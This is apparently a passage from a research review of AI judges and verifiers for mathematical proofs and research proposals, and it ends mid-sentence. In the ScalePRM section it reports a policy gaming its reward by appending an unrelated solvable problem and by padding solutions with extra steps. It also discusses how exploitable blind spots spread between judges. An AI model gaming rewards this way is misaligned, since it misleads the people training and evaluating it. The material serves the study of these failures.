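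On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the judge's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these quality ratings, so part of the rise may reflect a closer fit to the meta-verifier's scoring rather than better criticism. Kong and colleagues also used a model to rate reasons, and it agreed with human raters 96.7% of the time, but it could compare each reason with an expert's analysis, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier did not have.

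The policy trained against this judge also had to assess its own work. If *s* is the judge's score for the proof, *s*′ the policy's own score and *q* the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment, the reward was

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,q$$

The policy received a reward of 0.24 for a worthless proof if it accurately described the proof's flaws, and 0 if it called the proof perfect. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the judge could easily find the errors.

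### From many readings to one label

As the policy improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first helped the experts by showing them the flaws that the judge had reported. They then automated the labelling:

1. The judge writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a flaw *m* times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
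3. If at least *k* of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The main text gives no values for *n*, *m* and *k*, so this example uses *n* = 16 and *k* = 2. It assumes that each analysis independently has a 20% chance of finding a proof's only flaw, and that the meta-verifier always confirms a real one. At least one analysis then finds the flaw 97% of the time, since 1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.97. The procedure labels the proof flawed in 86% of cases, sets it aside in 11% and labels it correct in 3%.

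The meta-verifier matters most for valid proofs. If each analysis has a 10% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw, 81% of valid proofs will receive at least one false criticism. If the meta-verifier confirms a tenth of these criticisms, the procedure labels 85% of valid proofs correct, sets aside 14% and labels only 1% flawed.

If each of 16 analyses has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, a majority of them will almost never find it, so a simple majority vote would not work here. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting barely improved error detection on contest proofs. Rejecting a proof if any check reported a flaw worked better, and improved with more checks. Their best version also split the proof into smaller and smaller parts. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it rejected about 84% of invalid proofs, up from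 68%, but accepted 86% of valid ones, down from 92%.

### Evidence from DeepSeek's results

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure for this agreement in the main text.

Some of the evaluations also relied on the system's own judge. It rated the policy's proofs of 91 school-competition problems above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also scored the proofs in the experiment where they improved over successive revisions. Since the policy was trained to score well with earlier versions of this judge, these results can't show whether the two had come to share the same errors.

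The contest results are stronger evidence because experts graded them. The system fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human scored 90. It started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed them all, so unanimous approval was informative at this level of difficulty.

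*QED* (2026) reports a similar result in research mathematics, from a system that writes proofs for open problems. Its GPT-5.5 verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. With so few acceptances, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16% at the 95% confidence level.

These results show that a judge trained partly on its predecessors' labels can be good, but not how much those labels contributed. DeepSeek's judge had already learned from experts in earlier rounds, and Shao and colleagues don't compare the last two rounds with the same training using human labels. The contest scores also depended on a very large search.

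### Labels for individual steps

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels more directly. Qwen2.5-14B wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A verifier checked every solution 16 times without seeing the answer, and the majority verdict on each step became that step's label. A majority vote is suitable here because the verifier judges most steps correctly in a single check.

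The researchers then trained a 14B judge on about 63,000 of these examples. They tested it on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 scores below balance accuracy on flawed and correct solutions:

| How the verifier made the labels | 14B verifier | 32B verifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| One check | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| Majority of 16 checks | 65.1 | 67.5 |
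| Checks with the true answer | not tested | 66.4 |

Labels from the 14B verifier's repeated checks came within 1.3 points of labels that a larger model made using the true answers. When the 32B verifier made both kinds, the labels from repeated checking were 1.1 points better. Rahman and colleagues explain that a verifier given the true answer tends to approve bad steps that lead to it and reject good steps in solutions that reach a wrong answer.

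The 14B column comes closest to a judge training its successor, because the same model wrote the solutions, labelled them and was then trained as the new judge. Before training, the model scored 52.2 when prompted to judge. Training on labels from single checks raised its score by 9.6 points, and repeated checking added another 3.3. Some of the 9.6-point gain may come from practice with the task's format rather than better judgment.

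The researchers also labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the automatic labels. The majority verdicts matched the hand labels on 89% of steps, while single checks matched on 76%. If 16 checks were each right 76% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. The gap between 98% and 89% suggests that the verifier repeats the same mistakes on some steps, though errors in the hand labels could account for part of it.

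These labels also produced a useful reward. A 7B policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained against a judge that explained each verdict, and 43.9% when trained with true answers. A judge that gave verdicts without explanations scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 65.7 for the judge that explained them, but the policy trained against it reached only 44.1%. When the reward was agreement among the policy's own answers instead of a judge's verdict, training collapsed after 150 steps.

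The trained judges had serious weaknesses. In early runs, the policy learned to follow its attempt with an unrelated problem it could solve. The judge assessed the added problem and gave full marks, while real accuracy fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by allowing only one answer, with nothing after it. When they rewarded the share of correct steps, the policy split easy calculations into more steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. The judge's training data contained no such tricks. Rahman and colleagues trained only one generation of judges and kept each one fixed during reinforcement learning, so errors could not build up from one judge to the next.

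### When every check misses the same flaw

The 97% in the earlier example depends on the judge being able to find every flaw. Suppose instead that 30% of flawed proofs contain an error that the judge never notices, while each analysis still has a 20% chance of finding the error in each of the others. Sixteen analyses then catch 68% of flawed proofs, and 64 catch about 70%, which is the limit however many more are run.

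The blind spot affects the labels more when valid proofs are rare. Suppose 200 of 1,000 proofs are valid, and the procedure labels 85% of them as correct, as before. It also labels about 256 flawed proofs as correct, so 60% of the proofs labelled correct are flawed. Without the blind spot, that share would be about 12%. Training then rewards the next judge for accepting those 256 flawed proofs, which teaches it the old judge's blind spot.

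A common statistical formula describes how shared errors reduce the value of additional checks. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, together they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of answers with known preferences. Ten open-model judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. If repeated checks by one model had a correlation of 0.4, then 16 would be worth 2.3 independent checks and 64 would be worth 2.4. The formula describes the precision of an average, not the accuracy of a vote, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

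Models from different companies still often make the same errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be, and the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones doubled the independent information, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such case.

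Repeated machine checks can also agree on wrong labels for proofs. Yang and colleagues had people check the unanimous machine labels for ProofVerifier, and 12 of the 30 groups of proofs failed. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested several systems three times on 21 research-level proofs, and all three baseline systems repeatedly accepted some of the same invalid ones. A system that examined each step and then confirmed any flaw it found caught all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones.

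DeepSeek's training loop may make blind spots more likely. In each round, the policy starts from the judge's weights, and from the second round on, the judge starts from a model that combines the previous round's judging and proof-writing skills. Lu and colleagues found that judges generally miss more errors in answers from similar models. Further training may not correct this. According to *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, reinforcement learning improved judges' results on proofs but didn't make them better at identifying correct final answers. The paper's explanation is that judges often reward good style or procedure rather than valid mathematics.

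### Finding errors and confirming them separately

A different way of checking may find errors that repetition misses. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system called OSVerify for cases where valid proofs are rare and experts can read only a few candidates. The aim is to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of valid ones, such as 5%. If a share *p* of proofs is valid, and the judge rejects a share *R* of invalid proofs and *W* of valid ones, then the number of proofs that experts must read for each valid one they find is

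$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-R)}{p\,(1-W)}$$

OSVerify uses a proposer and a validator. The proposer looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in its halves and quarters, always with the full proof in view. The validator judges each proposed error 16 times, deciding each time whether it is serious, minor or imaginary. The system rejects the proof if enough of the verdicts on any one error are "serious". DeepSeek's meta-verifier does a similar job to the validator, but DeepSeek's judge reads the whole proof each time instead of searching it part by part.

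The table shows the share of invalid proofs rejected when at most 5% of valid ones may be lost. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b served as the judge throughout:

| Test set | Vote of 16 whole-proof checks | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Putnam problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (recent contests) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

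If 5% of proofs were valid, the Putnam figures imply that experts would read 13.3 proofs per valid proof with voting, 6.9 with OSVerify and 3.1 with the trained validator.

OSVerify also did better when both methods could use the same number of tokens, so extra computation does not explain the improvement. In a separate run, when the vote increased from 16 to 64 checks, the share of invalid proofs rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on the Putnam problems and stayed at 35.6% on the research problems. More checks give a more precise estimate of how often the judge rejects each proof, but this doesn't help if the judge rejects some invalid proofs no more often than it rejects some valid ones.

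Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the test sets, which can make a method look better than it is. They also set a threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions, aiming to reject at most 5% of valid ones. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and two of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none of the invalid proofs.

Using stronger models, the method also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the researchers examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions held after corrections. In a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, the method found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of review with leading Claude and GPT models had missed.

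OSVerify still can't reject a proof for an error that its proposer misses. On Hard2Verify it missed about 15% of invalid proofs, and training the validator did not help because the proposer now limited performance. Splitting the proof into smaller parts to search also brought little further gain after the second split.

The trained validator also learned from assisted checks. To label errors in invalid solutions, Nie and colleagues gave an untrained validator the reference answer and kept an error as serious only if at least three of five verdicts agreed. Without this screening, the share of invalid Putnam proofs that the trained validator rejected fell from 89.6% to 84.8%. They did not use OSVerify's own verdicts to train another judge, so its value for repeated self-training is unknown.

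### Which labels should experts check?

DeepSeek could send uncertain proofs to experts. *OPV* (2025) goes further by having experts label the cases where a verifier's repeated verdicts disagree most, then training the verifier on their corrections. This uses expert time efficiently when the verifier is unsure. But when the verifier makes the same mistake on every check, its verdicts agree, so the proofs that most need correction never reach an expert.

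Random samples avoid this problem. In the earlier example with 1,000 proofs, an expert who read a random 100 of the proofs labelled correct would expect to find about 60 flawed. Yang and colleagues ran their audit this way.

Experts also make mistakes, and strong judges can sometimes correct them. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed proofs that their method had rejected but the original graders had marked valid. In nine of 20 cases GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders missed, in nine it had objected to something minor, and in two its criticism was baseless. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 criticisms were baseless. An audit should therefore show experts the judge's specific objections, as well as a random sample of proofs to which it had none. Labels from a proof assistant, as in *LeanPRM* (2026), could add a check that is less likely to miss the same errors as a language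 model.

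## Can formal checkers or ordinary text supply the labels instead?

A judge that learns from its predecessor's labels can inherit its predecessor's blind spots. Labels from outside the system would avoid this, and they need not come from human labellers. He and colleagues point to procedures that make checking an answer much easier than finding it, and to text that people have already written. They argue that a proof assistant applies the same standard to proofs from strong and weak models, and that new text continues to contain material the model hasn't learned.

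A proof assistant can check only formal code, and most proofs are written in prose. Researchers have therefore used formal checkers to label training data for a learned judge, which then evaluates prose proofs without the checker. The checker's guarantee doesn't extend to that judge, which, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, is still a learned model that a policy can exploit.

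### How Lean labels a proof in prose

*LeanPRM* starts from about 17,800 theorems that already have a formal statement in Lean, most of them competition-style problems. Each theorem goes through four steps:

1. A Claude model writes a proof in a single attempt. It pairs every step in ordinary mathematical prose with a line of Lean code that carries out the same step.
2. Lean checks the code. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect.
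3. If a line fails, a second model call reads the error message and decides whether the mathematics or only the code is at fault. If it blames the code, it may try one repair that leaves the mathematics unchanged.
4. If all the code passes, the second call instead checks that the prose and the code make the same argument.

The judge trains only on the prose and the labels, so it never sees any Lean code.

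The model writing the proof gets no feedback from Lean, because it would use that feedback to correct the mistakes that the judge needs to learn from. It is also never told to make a mistake. This produced more natural errors than an earlier version of the procedure. Words such as "unjustified" or "invalid" revealed the failing step in 55.2% of the incorrect proofs from the earlier version, compared with 2.3% of those from the new one. The researchers removed these proofs.

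The final collection has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 step labels, with no human annotation. Of the proofs, 6,370 are correct and 4,264 contain an error. One source supplied 93% of the incorrect proofs and another supplied 75% of the correct ones, so guessing from the source alone would give the right verdict 85% of the time. To remove this shortcut, the researchers repeated proofs with the rarer verdict in the training data until correct and incorrect proofs were equally common within each source.

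### Reliable approvals, doubtful rejections

To audit the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 check a sample of the proofs without seeing how they were labelled. It disagreed with only one of the 52 "correct" labels, but found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled incorrect.

In a second audit, Opus 5 reviewed failing steps by type of error. In four categories that mostly reflect coding problems, such as citing a library theorem in the wrong form, it considered 77% to 93% of the steps sound. The researchers therefore discarded every proof whose first failure fell into one of these categories. They kept the mathematical categories, although Opus 5 also considered 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds. These two make up about half of the remaining errors.

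Many of the collection's "incorrect" labels may therefore be wrong. The true share could be lower than the audit suggests, because Claude models also wrote the proofs, and judges tend to miss errors in work by models from their own family. The labels err towards rejection, which is safer on hard problems. A judge trained on them may reject too many sound steps, but few of the examples teach it to accept a false one. Labels from an earlier judge, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, could instead teach it to accept false steps.

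### Lean labels against human labels

To compare the labels with human ones, the researchers trained a second copy of the 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on PRM800K, a widely used set of about 800,000 step labels that people assigned to short solutions of competition problems. They trained a third copy only to solve problems, with no training in judging. Each copy received 500 GRPO updates of 64 examples each.

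For a judge, the reward combined step labels with an overall verdict. If *R*_c is the share of correct steps that the judge labels correct and *R*_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, the reward for a proof with an error was

$$0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,\mathbf{1}[\text{verdict is right}]$$

where the last term is 0.3 for a right verdict and 0 otherwise. Suppose the last two of six steps are incorrect. A judge that flags only the sixth earns 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. A judge that approves everything earns nothing, because *R*_i is zero and the verdict is wrong.

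LeanPRM-Bench, the first test in the table, consists of 200 held-out proofs, and a judge must label every step of a proof correctly to get credit for it. The other four tests come from other researchers and each has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a column:

| 4B model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
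| Untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 74.3 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 | 83.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 47.4 | 74.9 |

Each test favours one judge, because LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same procedure as the Lean-labelled training data and ProcessBench contains short solutions like those in PRM800K. Lean also rejects any step without a sufficient justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. A judge trained on Lean labels will therefore sometimes flag a step before the one ProcessBench marks as the first error. The researchers think this explains most of that judge's deficit on ProcessBench, but they haven't tested it directly.

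On the other three tests, the judge trained on Lean labels led by 4 to 10 points. The labels may not explain the whole lead, because the Lean-labelled data consists of proofs and PRM800K does not. To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the proofs, someone would have to train a judge on the same proofs with labels from people or another model.

The model trained to solve problems got better at solving them, from 30.0% to 47.5% on its own validation set, but no better at judging. Although better solvers are usually better judges, training that improves one skill does not automatically improve the other.

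### Choosing among proofs of the same problem

The researchers tested whether a judge could pick out a correct proof from several attempts at the same problem. They used IMO-GradingBench, which has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems. They drew 16 proofs of a problem and let the judge choose one that it accepted. The judge trained on Lean labels chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the judge trained on PRM800K and 32.4% for a random choice. The PRM800K judge accepted about 79% of all proofs, although graders had marked only 30% as fully correct. That acceptance rate and the judge's balanced accuracy of 57% imply that it accepted about three-quarters of the proofs that were not fully correct.

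A gain of 3.5 points seems small for a judge with a balanced accuracy of 66%, but balanced accuracy pools the proofs of all the problems. A judge can therefore score well partly by accepting proofs of easy problems and rejecting proofs of hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two proofs of the same problem. GRPO, like selection, compares answers to the same question, so the selection result is probably the better guide to how the judge would work as a reward. The researchers suggest using the judge as a reward but did not train a policy against it.

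### Why the larger judge was no better

The researchers also trained judges with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training raised the LeanPRM-Bench score from 22.7 to 54.0 for the 0.6B judge, from 48.2 to 74.7 for the 4B judge and from 45.7 to 75.0 for the 8B judge. Doubling the size from 4B to 8B added almost nothing to the final score. On Hard2Verify, the 8B judge scored lower than the 4B judge, at 66.7 against 72.8, mainly because it more often gave answers in the wrong format. On the answers that a program could read, the two judges scored about the same.

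Wrong labels in LeanPRM-Bench could hide a difference between good judges, but the 4B and 8B judges also scored nearly the same on IMO-GradingBench (66.4 and 67.2), where people had graded the proofs. Leading commercial models scored 81 to 85 on the same test without special training, so both judges had plenty of room to improve. A separate 4B run with three times as many updates, most of them on earlier versions of the data, reached 71.8. Five hundred updates may have been too few for the larger model to benefit from its size. In *ProofVerifier*, however, larger judges did outperform smaller ones after training.

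*LeanPRM* argues that the same procedure can supervise stronger judges as models write longer and harder proofs. The procedure will also need harder theorems, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes on the existing ones. In the easier of the two main sources, only 284 of 5,071 proofs were incorrect. The harder theorems will also need formal statements, which are still much scarcer than theorems in prose.

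### Labels from simpler formal problems

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, avoided having to match prose to code. In their method, FoVer, language models solve problems already written in formal notation, and a formal tool labels each step. The judge trains on these formal solutions and then has to judge solutions in ordinary language.

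For logic problems, the tool is Z3, a program that searches for a way to make a set of statements all true. Suppose the premises are *A*, "*A* implies *B*" and "*B* implies *C*", and a model writes the step "*B*, and *A* implies *B*, therefore *C*". Z3 looks for a case in which the step's own premises are true but its conclusion is false. It finds one, with *A* and *B* true and *C* false, so the step is labelled "incorrect", even though *C* follows from the original premises.

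The researchers labelled 20,000 logic steps this way and another 20,000 steps with the proof assistant Isabelle, which checked proofs about school-level word problems. Half the steps in each group were wrong. Labelling took one model call per solution. A common alternative is to have a model continue from each step about eight times and count how often it reaches the right final answer. That method takes far more computation and requires an answer key.

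Training on formal notation helped the judges score solutions written in prose. On mathematics solutions from ProcessBench, the chance that a correct step outscored an incorrect one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one based on Qwen 2.5 7B. The gain was smaller when the judges chose the best of seven solutions. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama judge and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen judge.

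On tasks far from the training data, such as tracking objects as they change hands, the Llama judge improved by 6 points and the Qwen judge by 1. For a newer and stronger model, Qwen3-4B, the average over five tests rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%. Training on 10,000 steps worked about as well as training on all 40,000, so more labels on problems this simple would probably add little.

The formal standard also made the judge too strict in places. One solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step where the difference didn't matter. The untrained Llama model scored this step 1.00, and the trained judge scored it 0.68.

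### Rewards from text that people have written

Few subjects outside mathematics and programming have formal checkers, but every subject has text. A policy can read the beginning of a document, reason about what comes next and predict it, with the actual continuation serving as the label.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to reason before predicting the next token, with a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. Many tokens are easy to guess without reasoning, so they used a small model to find the uncertain ones and trained on those. Their method, RPT, raised a 14B model's accuracy on the hardest tokens from 20.4% to 23.8%.

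Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, rewarded any thought that makes the real next token more probable. If *x*ₜ is that token, *x*₍<ₜ₎ the text before it and *c* the policy's reasoning, the reward is

$$r(c) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where *p̄* is the probability without reasoning, according to a slowly updated average of the policy's earlier versions. A thought that raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 earns log 2, or about 0.69, and one that lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1 loses the same amount. The confidence rewards that led to collapse also used the policy's own probabilities, but for words that the policy itself had written. Here someone else wrote the words, so confidence in a wrong prediction lowers the reward.

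Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, had the policy predict whole sentences. Their method, RLPT, needs a learned judge to compare each prediction with the real text, because two sentences can express the same thing in different words. At first the judge required each prediction to match a single sentence, which was too strict because predictions often covered the content of several. Results improved when the judge accepted any prediction that matched the beginning of the following passage.

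The table shows average accuracy with and without each kind of training, both before and after later training that included reinforcement learning with known answers. The tests differ from row to row, and the last row covers only AIME 2024:

| Method and model | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---:|---:|
| RPT, 14B | 51.2 → 56.3 | 52.7 → 58.3 |
| RLP, 1.7B | 30.3 → 36.0 | 39.3 → 42.5 |
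| RLP, 12B | 42.8 → 61.3 | 65.3 → 68.1 |
| RLPT, 4B | 20.6 → 27.2 | 27.6 → 29.9 |

In three of the four rows, later training removed much of the advantage, which shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 for the 12B model. It seems ordinary post-training would have taught these models much of what they gained from text. RPT kept its whole lead, but its later training used only 256 questions and its test only 200, so a 5-point lead is about ten questions.

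Models still learn more from the text with the reward than with ordinary training. When Dong and colleagues trained their model to predict the same text in the usual way, without reasoning, its score fell from 51.2 to 10.7. In one comparison by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, the 1.7B model averaged 43.4 with RLP and 38.0 with ordinary training that used the same computation and 35 times as much text.

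The quality of the text matters because these rewards measure agreement with the writer, not correctness. RPT gives no reward for a valid argument that differs from the writer's, but full reward for repeating the writer's mistake. Dong and colleagues used published solutions to competition problems, and the RLPT team added selected questions and answers for mathematics, so people had already done much of the work of ensuring correctness. RLP also worked on general web pages, where it raised the 1.7B model's average from 34.2 to 42.1.

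All three methods train a policy rather than a judge. Their measured gains are in solving problems, and the solver in *LeanPRM* shows that such gains need not make a model better at judging. These methods could reduce the need for judges by making models more capable before reinforcement learning begins, but they don't provide a reward for tasks that have no written answer.

### Training a judge on ordinary text

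Ordinary text can also train a judge directly. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs from the beginnings and endings of web documents. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text, with no human labels, steadily improved reward models across several model families and sizes on two versions of RewardBench. However, RewardBench is a weak guide to wider ability, and a judge can learn which ending belongs to a document without learning whether the document is correct.

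Several of the same researchers ran a more controlled comparison with images. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) altered captions from the web and trained a judge to score each original above its altered version. They left the underlying model, Qwen3-VL, unchanged and trained only a few thousand parameters that read a score from one of its middle layers. They used labelled data only to choose that layer, which scored 5.8 points higher than the last one. The 32B version matched or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks, and training it took about a thousandth of the computation that fine-tuning would need.

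The result depended heavily on which comparisons the judge was trained on. Two judges trained on separate halves of the same data tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at recognising hallucinations (descriptions of things that aren't in the image). Altering captions is an easy way to produce labels, but the choice of alterations determines which errors the judge learns to detect.

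## Do learned judges work where answers cannot be checked, and what do forecasters assume?

Programs can label a judge's training data by altering captions or checking lines of Lean code, but they can't do this for questions such as which of two research projects is the better use of a year. To test a judge on such questions, researchers either compare it with experts or wait to see how the work turns out. In 2026 these two methods led to very different conclusions about what AI models can judge, and forecasts of AI progress depend partly on which conclusion is closer to the truth.

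### Ranking research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 motivating questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each one. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

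Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23% they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence.

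For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 candidate pairs. That left 92 pairs. Each researcher spent about half an hour on each question, so the scoring took about 90 hours, or roughly an hour of expert time per usable pair.

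The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

### How much can 92 pairs show?

A model that guessed on 92 independent pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5's 60% is at the edge of that range. Fable 5 was also the best of many models, and if 19 models all guessed independently, the highest score would average about 60%. But as Fable 5 reasoned for longer, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. The 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, so the real margins of error are wider than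 they would be for 92 independent pairs.

The human figure is also an estimate, because for many pairs no researcher outside the original discussion had read both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore took a score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair and compared the two scores, which gave 77% agreement over 85 pairs. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

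Noisy labels lower every score, including that of a perfect judge. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two experts each identify it with probability *q*, independently of one another. They then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

An agreement rate of 77% implies that *q* is about 0.87. A perfect judge would match 87% of the labels, and a model that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time. This noise makes the model look less accurate than it is, but it doesn't account for the gap between the model and the experts. If the experts share a mistaken view, though, a model could be marked wrong when it is right.

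The test may also be harder for models than ordinary research judgments. Graders based on Opus 4.6 filtered the proposals before any researcher saw them, which probably removed the weaknesses that a similar model could spot. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search.

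Some of the models' errors were systematic. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about 23% (an implied figure) of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The rubric told researchers not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question. The models saw the same rubric, but their written justifications relied on the question in 42% of the same-question pairs and 5% of the others. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

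Eighteen pairs is a tiny sample, but a policy rewarded by a judge with this bias could learn to write proposals that echo the question. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

### Rubrics, examples and past decisions

A rubric replaces one hard judgment with a list of smaller ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues proposed using such lists as training rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). If criterion *k* has weight *w*ₖ, and *c*ₖ is 1 when the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

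$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If four criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets only the first and third earns a reward of 0.6. Partial credit lets a policy learn from its attempts even when none of them is good, and a person can write the criteria once and reuse them for every attempt. But a learned judge still decides whether each criterion is met, and qualities missing from the list earn no reward.

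Experiments that used rubrics in training have exposed two problems. Liu and colleagues found that giving their judge a list of criteria brought it closer to the gold evaluator but did not prevent overoptimisation. Dash and colleagues trained a model to judge itself, and it came to approve nearly every item on its checklist.

In *TASTE*, the researchers' rubric did raise the accuracy of all five models tested with and without it. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences had mixed effects:

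| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The margins of error are about ten points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The models' justifications are more informative. When given examples, the models often looked for techniques that a particular researcher seemed to like. This shortcut reveals little about whether a proposal is good.

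Training a judge may work where prompting one fails. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, tested eleven leading models on research pitches in management, and the models barely beat chance. Models fine-tuned on journals' publication decisions did much better. The prompted models may therefore have lacked knowledge of the field's standard more than the ability to apply it. Journals produce these labels in large numbers as a by-product of their work, so collecting them takes far less time than labelling pairs for *TASTE*, which took an hour per pair. A judge trained on them will also learn the editors' habits and mistakes. *TastyBench* (2025) instead uses later growth in citations as its standard, which avoids relying on a few editors but favours work that happened to become fashionable.

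### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured judgment by its results on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but it wrote no code. A fixed coding agent carried out each experiment and reported the result. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, and its final score came from a hidden test set.

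Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the best attempt at each task became the baseline. The main measure, the compute multiplier, is

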